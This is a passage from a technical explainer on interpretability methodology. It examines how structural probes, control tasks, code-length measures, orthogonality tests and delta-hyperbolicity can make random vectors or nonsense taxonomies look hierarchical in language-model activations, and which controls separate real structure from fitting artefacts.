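Penalties can be very effective at keeping a model from fitting pure noise. *ExplainIt!* (2019), a paper on diagnosing faults in computer systems, simulated 1,000 data points with 500 irrelevant predictors. Ordinary regression would have an expected R² of about 0.5. Adding a penalty, with its strength tuned on held-out data, brought R² close to zero. A penalty that is too weak leaves most of the model's capacity in place, so using one doesn't by itself rule out fitting noise.

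In *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, a penalty that pushes a probe to use fewer dimensions reduced its fit to random trees proportionally more than its fit to WordNet. As the probe went from 263 dimensions to 52, its correlation with WordNet distances fell from 0.81 to 0.74. For random trees, the probe went from 399 dimensions to 13, and the correlation on the training data fell from 0.22 to 0.16.

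Even before the penalty, an ordinary distance probe reached a correlation of only 0.24 on random trees for the sentences it had trained on, compared with 0.84 for real grammar on new sentences. The correlation was low because a single probe had to fit a different random tree for every sentence. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs of words but only 19 independent differences between their activations. At width 1,024, the theorem guarantees an exact fit for up to 53 such sentences, if these differences are linearly independent across all the sentences. Based on a parameter count, exact fits to arbitrary trees should become impossible beyond about 2,760 such sentences.

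A taxonomy probe often lacks this protection because it has only one tree to fit. With one vector of width 4,096 per noun, it can fit any taxonomy of up to 4,097 nouns. If the researcher instead uses activations from ten sentences per noun, the limit falls to 409, because the probe must also map each noun's ten activations to the same point. Averaging the ten into one vector raises the limit back to 4,097.

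## Which controls separate structure in the activations from the probe's own fitting?

A distance probe can fit a nonsense taxonomy of a few thousand nouns perfectly, so its score on the nouns it trained on is weak evidence about the network. Researchers usually address this by testing the probe on data it hasn't seen, but whether this works depends on which data they hold out.

### Hold out nodes, not pairs

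A distance probe trains on pairs of nouns, so holding out a random fifth of the pairs for testing still leaves every noun in the training data. With 1,000 nouns, each one appears in about 800 training pairs. Training therefore gives every noun a position, and those positions also determine the distances for the held-out pairs.

A randomly relabelled taxonomy shows how bad this leak is. Suppose we shuffle the nouns among the nodes, and a full-rank probe then fits every pair exactly except one, which it never saw. The missing pair consists of two bottom nodes, x and y, that are t edges apart. In an exact squared-distance copy, the edge above x has length 1 and is perpendicular to every other edge, and the same goes for the edge above y. Since the training pairs include everything except the distance between x and y, they leave only the angle θ between these two edges open. The parents of x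 and y are t − 2 edges apart, so

‖Bx − By‖² = (t − 2) + (2 − 2 cos θ) = t − 2 cos θ.

If the tree distance is 20, the probe's prediction must lie between 18 and 22, an error of at most 10%, even though the taxonomy is nonsense and the probe never trained on this pair.

Holding out many pairs at once leaves the probe more freedom, but lowering its rank removes most of that freedom. At rank 64, the positions of 1,000 nouns are described by at most 64,000 numbers, which about 400,000 training pairs constrain. A probe that fits those pairs well should predict the other 100,000 almost as well, regardless of which tree it was trained to fit.

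The researcher can remove the leak by holding out 200 nouns and every pair that includes one of them. In the shuffled taxonomy, given the positions of the 800 training nouns, the other 200 are equally likely to fill the remaining nodes in any order. So the covariance between the probe's distances and the tree distances among those 200 nouns is exactly zero on average over relabellings, for any width, rank or training method.

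Both nouns in a test pair must be absent from the training set. If one of them was in it, the probe has learned whether that noun sits near the middle of the tree or at the edge. In a large complete binary tree, a node's depth has a correlation of about 0.41 with its distance to another node chosen at random. So a probe could reach a correlation of about 0.4 on pairs of one training noun and one new noun, even with a nonsense taxonomy.

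In a real taxonomy, a held-out noun usually has close relatives in the training set. If the probe has learned where "eagle" belongs and the network's vector for "owl" is similar, the probe will place "owl" roughly correctly. This result reflects real similarity in the activations, but a network that only groups similar things together could produce it too. Holding out a whole branch, such as all the birds, is a harder test because the probe has to arrange concepts whose close relatives were not in the training set. Holding out whole trees is an even harder test to pass, but it is easy to set up for grammar because every sentence has its own tree.

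### Testing on new sentences

In 2019, Hewitt and Manning trained one matrix B on all the training sentences of the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-parsed newspaper text, and tested it on sentences not used in training. They also gave the probe several inputs that contain useful information about words but no learned grammar.

| Input to the probe | Edges recovered | Rank correlation with tree distance |
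|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| ELMo's word vectors, passed through a random network | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo's word vectors, averaged with their neighbours' | 51.7% | 0.61 |
| No activations: join each word to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word vectors alone | 26.8% | 0.44 |

The exact-fit theorem doesn't undermine this result. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) reports 39,832 sentences and 950,028 words in the training portion of the treebank. These give about 910,000 independent differences between words in the same sentence, and a probe of width 1,024 can map at most 1,024 of them to arbitrary targets. The sentences also contain more than 10 million pairs of words, roughly 20 for each free parameter in a full-rank probe and 170 for each one at rank 64. The rank-64 probe is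 the fairer comparison, since it did about as well. Even if a probe had memorised the training trees, that would not help it on new sentences with new trees.

The random network is a stronger reason not to read 82.5% as the amount of grammar in BERT. It has the same structure and width as a layer of ELMo, but its weights are random, so it mixes each word's vector with those around it without any training. The probe still recovered almost 60% of the edges from the mixed vectors. Hewitt and Manning found that these trees were mostly simple variations on the chain that joins each word to the next.

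ELMo scores 17.2 points higher than the random network. This is the cleanest estimate of what training on context added, since the two networks have the same width and start from the same word vectors. BERT-large scores 22.7 points higher than the random network, but it also has a different architecture. Both gains are large. The random network still contains some learned information, because its word vectors come from a trained model.

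Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, found a similar gap with a different kind of tree and probe. A constituency tree groups words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. Arps and colleagues trained three linear classifiers on the activations of neighbouring words and rebuilt each sentence's tree from the predicted labels. They scored the trees with labelled F1, which combines the share of true phrases found with the share of predicted phrases that are right. The score was 82.6 for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and 51.4 for a version of BERT with trained word vectors and otherwise random weights. BERT itself reached 80.4, so the gap is almost as large when the two networks have the same design.

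They also worried that the probe might rely on meaning instead of grammar, so they replaced two thirds of the words with others that occur in the same grammatical contexts. The resulting sentences were grammatical but made no sense. The score fell to 72.8, but the random network's score fell too, and the gap was still 28 points.

### The score can change the verdict

Hewitt and Manning's random network has a rank correlation of 0.73, which would look impressive on its own. But even the chain reaches 0.58, because words close together in a sentence tend to be close together in its tree. Orhan and colleagues found the same problem in speech models. The distances in models trained on music or environmental sounds had fairly high correlations with grammatical trees, but they matched a plain chain about as well. Only the models trained on English speech matched the trees better than the chain.

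In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) kept the probe's distance formula and its matrix, but trained the matrix to get the tree's edges right instead of all the pairwise distances. The new probe recovered 11.1 percentage points more of the edges in English, and recovered more edges in seven of the nine languages. The original probe had a higher rank correlation in all nine.

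As expected, each probe did better on the measure closest to its training objective. But an 11-point change is about half the gap between BERT-large and the random network. A control is therefore useful only if it has the same training objective, scoring measure and amount of tuning as the real probe. If the researcher reports the best of 40 layers for the real tree, they should also report the best layer for the control.

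### Control tasks and selectivity

Probing a random network changes the activations but keeps the true labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, instead kept ELMo's activations and replaced the labels with random ones.

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "run" might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can only learn this by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

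| Probe on ELMo, layer 1 | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The neural network probe is no better than the linear probe at real tagging, but it is far better at memorising arbitrary labels. Reducing either probe to 10 dimensions hardly affects the real task. Selectivity also helps to compare activations. A linear probe tagged words almost as accurately from a random network (96.3%) as from ELMo's second layer (96.6%), but selectivity was 20.6 for the random network and 31.4 for ELMo. The probe therefore relied less on memorised words when it used ELMo, so the similar accuracies don't show that the layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

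Hewitt and Liang also built a control for grammatical edges, in which each word always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Even a bilinear probe, which resembles a distance probe because it scores pairs of words with a single matrix, had a selectivity of only 6.6 against this control. The neural-network probe scored higher on the control (93.0) than on real grammar (92.3).

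This control may be too easy. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, looked for the lowest rank at which a probe comes within 5 percentage points of its best accuracy. For parts of speech in BERT's eighth layer, real tags needed 7 dimensions and random tags needed 256. For edges, the real task needed 13 and the control needed 12. Hernandez and Andreas suggest that the edge control is easy to memorise because it has only three possible rules per word. So a low rank can be evidence of structure only if a control of similar difficulty needs a higher one.

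Selectivity can also mislead because a network's activations encode which word is which, so a high control score can mean either that the probe is very flexible or that the words are very easy to tell apart. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that prompts a language model and reaches 74.48% on random tags. Judged by selectivity, it would be the least trustworthy probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Selectivity remains the standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends it for judging whether a probe's accuracy reflects the probe's own capacity.

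### A shuffled control for a taxonomy

The equivalent for a taxonomy keeps the tree fixed and moves the nouns:

1. Assign the nouns to the tree's nodes in a random order. The target for two nouns is now the distance between their new nodes.
2. Train a new probe from scratch with the same rank, penalties and tuning as the real one.
3. Score it on the same split.
4. Repeat with many random orders, and compare the real score with the whole range of shuffled ones.

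Shuffling the nouns among the tree's positions keeps the tree's shape and the number of pairs at each distance. Shuffling the list of distances instead would almost never produce the distances of a tree. The result could be much harder to fit than any taxonomy, which would make the real probe look better than it should.

This control measures how much of the score on the training nouns comes from the probe's capacity to fit. On held-out nouns, the shuffled scores average zero, as explained earlier, so the control mainly shows how far a score can differ from zero by chance.

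*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses a control of this kind for geographical knowledge. It permutes the targets ten times, and reports how much smaller the probe's error is on the real targets:

error reduction = 1 − (error on real targets / average error on shuffled targets).

For distances, the percentage reduction in error is a better measure than a difference in accuracy. If a probe is off by 1.5 edges on the real tree and 2 edges on shuffled ones (invented numbers), the error reduction is 25%. Ten shuffles are rather few for a significance test, because a random labelling would have a 1 in 11 chance of beating all ten. With 99 shuffles, the chance is 1 in 100.

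A full shuffle is also a weak control, because it destroys broad categories and fine distinctions together. Suppose a probe recovers only which half of a large complete binary tree each noun belongs to. Nouns in the same half are on average four edges closer than nouns in different halves, and that difference alone gives a correlation of about 0.58 with tree distance. A probe that only separated living things from everything else could therefore easily score higher than every full shuffle.

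To test whether the probe recovers anything finer than the large branches, the researcher can shuffle nouns only within each branch, swapping animals only with other animals, for example. If the score hardly drops, the probe had learned little beyond the branches. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for a different problem. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning, inserted into another run, will lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state is. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance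 and 1 is perfect.

*H-Probes* avoids part of the problem by changing its random labels from tree to tree, so a probe can't memorise where each label belongs.

### When simple probes prefer random vectors

These controls suggest using the simplest probe that works. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue against taking this too far. They trained probes of varying complexity on BERT's activations, on random vectors (a fixed one for each word) and on one-hot vectors, which give every word its own axis. When they considered only the simplest probes, one-hot and random vectors almost always seemed to encode more grammar than BERT did, a result they call nonsensical.

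Word identity is enough for most of the tasks researchers had been using. Pimentel and colleagues found that looking up each word in a dictionary of training labels gets 86% of English parts of speech right. A very simple probe can read word identity from a one-hot vector, which contains nothing else, whereas BERT's activations mix it with other information.

Choosing the most accurate probe doesn't work either, since a powerful enough probe could parse the sentence from the words alone. Pimentel and colleagues therefore plot accuracy against complexity and compare the whole curves. They also recommend harder tasks, such as recovering complete grammatical trees. On that task, the area under the curve in English was 0.57 for BERT, 0.39 for random vectors and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT also scored highest in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. In Marathi, however, its score of 0.25 was about the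 same as the 0.24 for random vectors and slightly below the 0.27 for fastText, a model that gives each word a fixed vector.

The objection applies fully to a taxonomy, where each noun has one place in the tree and its identity determines that place. One-hot vectors for 4,000 nouns are affinely independent, so a full-rank probe can fit any taxonomy to them exactly. This fit doesn't extend to new nouns, because the column of B for an unseen noun's axis gets no training signal, and the noun's position depends only on that column's random initial values. Random vectors fail too, since a new noun's vector is unrelated to those in the training set. Testing on held-out nouns therefore removes the advantage these vectors had on the training nouns, without requiring a decision about how simple the probe should be.

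### Counting the cost of the probe

A few months before *Pareto Probing*, Voita and Titov had proposed another way to account for a probe's complexity. They measured how many bits it takes to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe helps compress the labels, but a complicated probe adds bits of its own. A probe that memorises nonsense labels may therefore be accurate but still take many bits to send them.

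Their "online code" accounts for this without describing the probe's weights. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. The sender and receiver both train the same probe on those labels and use it to compress the next block. They then retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process with larger and larger blocks. Each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the current probe gives to the correct answer. If the activations contain a simple pattern, the probe learns it early and most labels take few bits, whereas a probe that has to memorise words one at a time needs more bits per label for much longer.

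On ELMo's context-free word vectors, a neural-network probe was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), so selectivity, the real-tag accuracy minus the random-tag accuracy, would be negative. But encoding the random tags took 302 kilobits, while encoding the real ones took only 173. In ELMo's first layer, the code lengths were 515 and 96 kilobits. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison on the context-free vectors with ten versions of the probe. Eight of the ten were more accurate on the random tags, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten.

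Code length also separates trained networks from random ones. On a larger set of texts, encoding the tags took 462 kilobits with ELMo's context-free vectors, 294 after random layers and 192 with the trained first layer. Accuracy rose only from 95.7% with the random network to 97.8% with the trained one. As in Hewitt and Manning's experiment, though, a good part of the gain over the context-free vectors came from random mixing of neighbouring words.

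Pimentel and colleagues object that the code length depends on which probes are defined as simple in advance, and a researcher could choose that definition to favour a particular result. This objection applies to the version of the method that describes the probe's weights explicitly. The online code doesn't describe the weights, but its length still depends on the type of probe and how it learns, because the sender and receiver must agree on these before they start.

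The online code could also work for distances, given a formula for the probability of each size of error. The blocks would have to consist of nouns, because with blocks of pairs the probe would soon have been trained on every noun, and even the distances in a nonsense taxonomy would then take few bits to send.

### How well does the WordNet result hold up?

Orhan and colleagues reported a correlation of about 0.41 for WordNet, using a dataset of 35,352 nouns and a probe of rank 200. They put about 20% of the nouns in each WordNet category, such as mammals, in the test set and calculated the correlation only from pairs of test nouns.

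This design rules out the probe's fitting capacity as the explanation for the score. Llama 2 7B, one of the two best models Orhan and colleagues tested, has width 4,096, and the probe trained on about 28,000 nouns, far too many for an exact fit. Even a full-rank linear map from random vectors of that width would recover only about 14% of the variance of the training positions. With a shuffled taxonomy, the probe's score on the test nouns would average zero, however much it had memorised about the training nouns. Orhan and colleagues don't report a shuffled control, but on this split it would add little beyond an estimate of the noise. Their two-dimensional pictures of the taxonomy are weaker evidence than the score because they show training and test nouns together.

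The baselines are a bigger weakness. The untrained network and the networks trained on music, environmental sounds and French are all speech models, so the comparison has no untrained Llama 2. For the speech models, the controls mattered a great deal. A large model trained on French scored 0.126 on English nouns, compared with 0.147 for a model of the same size trained on English, so most of the apparent taxonomy came from the sound of the words.

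A similar shortcut is possible in text models, since "dog" and "hunting dog" share a word, and a random network would probably give them similar activations. The scores for text models rise from the early to the middle layers. Orhan and colleagues take this as a sign that the network computes the hierarchy instead of just reading it off the tokens, but random layers also improved on ELMo's word vectors, so a rise across layers isn't enough to show that. Their better evidence is that a Pythia text model's score increased during training. The network's design and the shared words stayed the same, so the increase must come from something the model learned.

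The network may still have learned only fairly coarse distinctions. The split leaves most of each category in the training set, so the probe is never tested on a branch it hasn't seen. Orhan and colleagues left out verbs and adjectives because a probe could score well just by telling parts of speech apart, and the same concern applies to broad categories of nouns. In a complete binary tree, knowing only which half each noun belongs to gives a correlation of 0.58, well above 0.41. WordNet is less regular, so its top-level categories would give a different figure. Shuffling within those categories would show how much of the 0.41 comes from finer distinctions, and holding out whole branches would show whether the probe's map works beyond the categories it trained on.

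## Which tree-like patterns do random vectors show without a trained probe?

Some researchers look for hierarchies without training a probe on tree distances. They check whether certain vectors are perpendicular, or whether the raw distances resemble those of any tree. A probe can't create the match in these tests, but random vectors still pass several of them.

### A child concept as its parent plus a perpendicular step

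A language model chooses its next token by comparing its last activation with a fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary, called the token's unembedding. The larger the inner product between the two, the more probable the token. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), Park, Choe and colleagues looked for WordNet's hierarchy among the unembeddings of Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B.

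Suppose some vector stands for "animal", so that adding it to the last activation makes animal words more probable. It shouldn't also make mammals more probable relative to birds, or it would stand for a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". Park and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. In the ideal case, every animal token has the same inner product with the "animal" vector, and every other token has an inner product of zero. They prove that then

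parent · (child − parent) = 0.

A child concept's vector is its parent's vector plus a perpendicular one, so "bird" is "animal" plus whatever is specific to birds. The theorem also implies that the step from animal to bird is perpendicular to the step from bird to owl, as it is when squared distances between vectors exactly match the distances in a tree.

Whether two vectors are perpendicular depends on the coordinates, and Park and colleagues whiten the unembeddings first:

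g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ),

where γ(y) is the unembedding of token y and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix over the whole vocabulary. The new vectors have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. Applying the reverse scaling to the activations leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so its behaviour gives no reason to prefer the original coordinates. The aim of whitening is to make concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and the sex it refers to, perpendicular.

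The researchers collected at least 50 tokens for each of 593 noun categories. They estimated each category's vector with linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction along which the category's tokens all score about the same and well above zero. In Gemma, the cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to zero across the hierarchy. Results were similar for verbs and for LLaMA-3. Without whitening, the cosines were not close to zero.

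### Any nested categories pass the test

Critics of the paper ran its code on five made-up categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated objects, and found the same right angles. They also found right angles for animal words after replacing Gemma's unembeddings with random ones. "Joy" and "sadness" were perpendicular too, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

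A short calculation explains most of this. Suppose the token vectors are all perpendicular and have length 1, and let the vector for a category be the average of its tokens. If the parent has n tokens and the child has m of those, then

- parent · parent = n × (1/n)² = 1/n
- parent · child = m × (1/n)(1/m) = 1/n

The two are equal, so parent · (child − parent) = 0, whatever the words mean.

For example, suppose we call tulip, Tuesday, gravy and saxophone "glorps", and call tulip and Tuesday "small glorps". With one axis per word, the average is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) for the parent category, glorps, and (½, ½, 0, 0) for small glorps. The step from the first average to the second is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), which is perpendicular to the parent. This depends on averaging. If we summed the word vectors instead, the parent would be (1, 1, 1, 1), the step would be (0, 0, −1, −1), and their inner product would be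 −2.

Gemma has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be perpendicular. Whitening brings them close to perpendicular by making the variance 1 in every direction. In d dimensions, the average squared length of a token vector is then exactly d, and so is the average squared inner product of two randomly drawn tokens. The typical inner product is therefore √d, which is 1/√d of the average squared length. For Gemma, this ratio is 0.022 whatever the network learned.

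If the token vectors are random, with independent, normally distributed coordinates, the parent's average and the step to the child are statistically independent. The cosine between them varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.022, as it does for any two random directions. Park and colleagues derive the same cancellation for random vectors in an appendix and note that their estimated vectors resemble averages.

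They also found that sibling categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish form the corners of a simplex. A few random vectors in 2,048 dimensions do too, because they are affinely independent, and any affinely independent points form the corners of a simplex.

### Breaking the nesting and breaking the meaning

Park and colleagues anticipated part of the objection and ran several controls. These differ in whether the child's tokens remain a subset of the parent's, and in whether the tokens in a category have related meanings. The made-up categories fit into the same scheme:

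| Test | Child nested in parent? | Related words in each category? | Cosine of parent and step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hierarchy | yes | yes | near 0 |
| Real categories, random parent | no | yes | far from 0 |
| Token vectors shuffled among the words | yes | no | near 0 |
| Made-up hierarchy | yes | no | near 0 |
| Real hierarchy, separate 70% samples | partly | yes | near 0 |
| Shuffled vectors, separate 70% samples | partly | no | about −0.2 |

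The random parent was meant to show that the right angles aren't just a by-product of high dimension. With a random parent, the cosine would be far from zero for almost any vectors. If two unrelated vectors a and b are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between a and b − a is −1/√2, or about −0.71, because a is subtracted from b. The control therefore shows that the right angles depend on nesting, but it can't show that they depend on meaning. They also appear with shuffled vectors and made-up hierarchies, so they don't require meaning.

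The last two rows of the table come from a better test. Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from its own random 70% of the tokens, so that some of the child's tokens were missing from the parent's sample. The cosine stayed near zero for the real vectors and fell to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones. They point out that −0.2 is far from trivial in so many dimensions. It is nine standard deviations from zero for random directions.

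Sampling alone accounts for a value of that size. For averages of perpendicular tokens, parent · parent rises to 1/(0.7n), because the parent's sample is smaller, while parent · child stays at 1/n on average. If the parent has r times as many tokens as the child, the expected cosine works out at

−0.3 / √(r − 0.4),

which is −0.24 for a parent twice the size of the child and −0.16 for one four times the size.

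The real vectors don't show this effect because the tokens in a real category have a component in common, so two different samples of animal words have nearly the same average. The learned property that the test detects is therefore the similarity of words within a category. Once the averages are stable, the right angles again follow partly from arithmetic. If the children cover the parent category without overlapping, the parent's average is the weighted average of the children's averages. The steps from the parent's average to the children's averages then cancel out when weighted the same way, so their inner products with the parent's average have a weighted average of zero, whatever the vectors are.

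Two of the paper's other results are more informative than the right angles. In the first, the researchers fitted each category's vector to 70% of its words and tested it on the rest. The unseen words scored near 1, the ideal score for a member, and random words scored near 0. With shuffled vectors, the unseen words scored near 0 too.

If tokens are perpendicular, the cosine between a parent with n tokens and a child with m of them is √(m/n), or 0.5 if the child has a quarter of the parent's tokens. The cosine between two categories with no tokens in common is zero. When Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors, parents still resembled their children but siblings no longer resembled each other, as these cosines predict. With the real vectors, siblings such as bird and mammal were similar. Nesting can't produce that similarity, but word co-occurrence might.

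In the same paper, adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" to the last activation raised the log-odds of animal tokens over plant tokens by 5.1 on average, and changed the log-odds of reptiles over mammals by only −0.06. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers estimated the direction from the same tokens on which they measured its effect. With two made-up categories of 300 random vectors each, whitened at Gemma's width, the same intervention would change the log-odds between the categories by about √(2 × 2,048/300) ≈ 3.7, and the log-odds within them by zero on average.

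### A perfect score for a star

Delta-hyperbolicity needs no list of categories. It measures how far a set of distances departs from those of some tree, whichever tree that is. Number any four points from 1 to 4, and write d₁₂ for the distance between points 1 and 2, and so on. There are three ways to split the points into two pairs, and each split gives a sum of two distances:

d₁₂ + d₃₄, d₁₃ + d₂₄ and d₁₄ + d₂₃.

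For these four points, δ is half the gap between the largest sum and the second largest. In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal, so δ is zero. For example, the sums for owl, eagle, shark and salmon are 4, 8 and 8. For the corners of a square with side length 1, the sums are 2, 2 and 2.83, so δ is 0.41.

The traditional measure for a whole set is the largest δ of any four points. In *Hyperbolicity, slimness, and minsize, on average*, Gilbert and Yim (2024) instead study the average δ over random sets of four points, which a few unusual points affect less. Researchers often divide δ by the diameter, the largest distance in the set, so that the result doesn't depend on scale.

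If all the points are equally far apart, the three sums are equal and δ is zero. This is correct, because the leaves of a star are also equally far apart, and a star is a tree. But a star has only one level, so no two leaves are more closely related than any other two. Random points in a high-dimensional space are nearly equidistant, so their δ is nearly zero. Gilbert and Yim give the example of points drawn from a Gaussian (normal) distribution, whose average δ falls to zero as the dimension grows, even though δ has no upper limit in flat space as a whole. They warn that someone who measures a small δ could wrongly conclude that the data came from a hyperbolic space.

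The same thing happens in networks. In a random regular graph, where every node has the same number of links and the links are otherwise random, the largest δ grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes, but the average δ hardly grows. Gilbert and Yim's proof needs only the fact that distances in such a graph vary little around their mean. They remark that it barely uses the geometry of the four points.

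How small is δ for random points? Suppose n points come from a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, with a typical distance D between them. A squared distance is ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y. The lengths of all four points appear once in each of the three sums, so to a good approximation they cancel when we compare the sums. What remains in each sum is a pair of inner products, which make it vary with a standard deviation of D/√(2d). These variations are nearly independent and nearly normal. The largest of three independent normal values exceeds the second largest by 0.846 standard deviations on average, so

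average of 2δ / diameter ≈ 0.846 / √(2d) ≈ 0.6 / √d,

if the diameter is not much more than D. This is about 2% in 768 dimensions and 0.9% in 4,096.

An exact squared-distance copy of a tree can score as less tree-like than random points in 4,096 dimensions. In such a copy of the seven-node animal tree, straight-line distances are the square roots of the tree distances. Averaged over all 35 sets of four nodes, 2δ divided by the diameter is 3.6%, which is higher than the value for the random points.

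### When 1% counts as a hierarchy

Zhong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Dimensional Cognitive States in Large Language Models under Cognitive Crowding*, used δ to argue that human cognitive states form a hierarchy. They collected 6,514 posts from the platform X on four topics and had experts label each post's emotion, thinking style, stance and intent. For all four topics, 2δ divided by the diameter averaged between 1.0% and 1.1%. Zhong and colleagues call this strong evidence of a tree-like structure.

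The network they then train on the posts takes vectors with 4,096 coordinates. If they measured δ using straight-line distances between vectors of that length, random points would score about 0.9%, which is slightly more tree-like than the reported 1.0% to 1.1%. Random points in roughly 3,000 to 3,600 dimensions would give the reported values.

This doesn't show that the posts lack a hierarchy. Text embeddings usually vary much more in some directions than in others, and d in the formula should then be the effective dimension,

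(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where the λ are the variances along the principal components. A lower effective dimension would raise the random level and make a score of 1% more impressive. A single outlying post would have the opposite effect, because it enlarges the diameter.

A suitable control would shuffle the posts' values separately along each principal component, which keeps the variance in every direction but breaks up any grouping of the posts. If the real δ isn't clearly below the shuffled one, there is no evidence of a tree. Shuffling the labels instead wouldn't change δ, because δ doesn't use them.

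Zhong and colleagues also argue that language models confuse cognitive states because flat space has too little room for the hierarchy. According to their theorem, a tree with b branches per node and depth k needs a radius of at least order b^(k/d) in d flat dimensions. This radius grows exponentially with depth, but slowly when d is large, because the exponent is divided by d. Their labels allow 9 × 8 × 3 × 7 = 1,512 combinations. Using that number for b^k and a width of 4,096 for d gives 1,512^(1/4,096), or about 1.002, so the theorem requires practically no extra room.

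Their training experiment is better evidence for hyperbolic space than the value of δ. The full system labelled all four aspects correctly for 15.5% of posts, compared with 12.2% for a version that used flat space. The improvement suggests that hyperbolic geometry helped this system learn, whether or not the posts' original embeddings resemble a tree.

### Scores above the geometric limit

In *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured δ on a much larger scale. They took the activations of all the tokens in a prompt at one layer, sampled 2,000 sets of four, and divided the resulting δ by the diameter. Repeating this for every layer of ten models, on four collections of prompts, gave 818,904 measurements.

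They report that the middle layers are the least tree-like. In Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, the medians are 0.995 to 0.996 in the middle layers and 0.549 to 0.676 in the final layer. They suggest that the middle layers must represent many kinds of relation at once, and that the final layers compress these into something simpler.

However, such values are impossible under the paper's definition. Yang and colleagues state that they use straight-line distances, for which δ can never exceed 0.293 of the diameter. The proof uses Ptolemy's inequality, which holds for any four points in flat space. If we multiply the two distances in each of the three sums instead of adding them, no product is larger than the other two products added together.

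1. Let a and b be the two distances in the largest sum, with a ≥ b, and let S be the second-largest sum.
2. The product of two distances is at most a quarter of the square of their sum. The two smaller sums are at most S, so Ptolemy's inequality gives ab ≤ S²/4 + S²/4 = S²/2. Hence S ≥ √(2ab).
3. By definition, 2δ = a + b − S, so 2δ ≤ a + b − √(2ab).
4. If b is at least half of a, the right-hand side is greatest when a and b both equal the diameter. It is then (2 − √2) times the diameter.
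5. If b is less than half of a, the triangle inequality gives S ≥ a. Then 2δ ≤ b, which is less than half the diameter.

In both cases, δ is at most 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.293 of the diameter. The corners of a square reach this limit.

In flat space, δ can be at most 0.293 of the diameter, but every median in the atlas's tables is higher, and the smallest is 0.310. Using another kind of distance wouldn't explain the atlas's value of 0.996, because the triangle inequality alone limits δ to half the diameter. A missing factor of 2 wouldn't explain it either, because 2δ in flat space is at most 0.586 of the diameter.

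The paper doesn't explain these values. The middle layers are particularly puzzling if one token's activation is far larger than all the others there, as happens in some language models. That token would be nearly the same long distance from every other token. This distance would appear once in each of the three sums and almost cancel, so the correct ratio in those layers would be close to 0, not 1.

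Yang and colleagues mention a control with randomly initialised weights, covering one architecture and two collections of prompts. They regard it as initial evidence that the measurements depend on what the network learned as well as on its design. On programming problems, a Qwen model specialised for code had a final-layer median score of 0.438, compared with 0.676 for the general base model. In a follow-up with 50 of these problems, the code model scored lower on all 50 prompts and on 45 of the 50 generated answers. The two models evidently arrange their activations differently, but a lower score can't be taken to mean a more tree-like arrangement until someone establishes what the score measures.

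### Random points that become ultrametric

An ultrametric is a distance that satisfies a stricter version of the triangle inequality:

d(x, z) ≤ max( d(x, y), d(y, z) ) for any three points.

In an ultrametric, the two longest sides of every triangle are equal. Among the bottom nodes of the animal tree, for example, owl and eagle are 2 apart, and each is 4 from shark. The distances between the bottom nodes of any tree whose branches all have the same length form an ultrametric, so researchers often treat an ultrametric as a sign of a hierarchy.

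Murtagh (2018), in *The Remarkable Simplicity of Very High Dimensional Data*, found that random points become ultrametric as the dimension grows. He sampled 300 triangles from each set of points and counted those that were approximately equilateral or isosceles with a short base, meaning that their two larger angles were within two degrees of each other. One set was a Gaussian cloud of 100 points, and another had two well-separated clusters of 100 points each.

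| Dimensions | One cloud: isosceles | One cloud: equilateral | Two clusters: isosceles | Two clusters: equilateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 1% | 8% | 0% |
| 200 | 23% | 14% | 19% | 4% |
| 2,000 | 4% | 77% | 42% | 20% |
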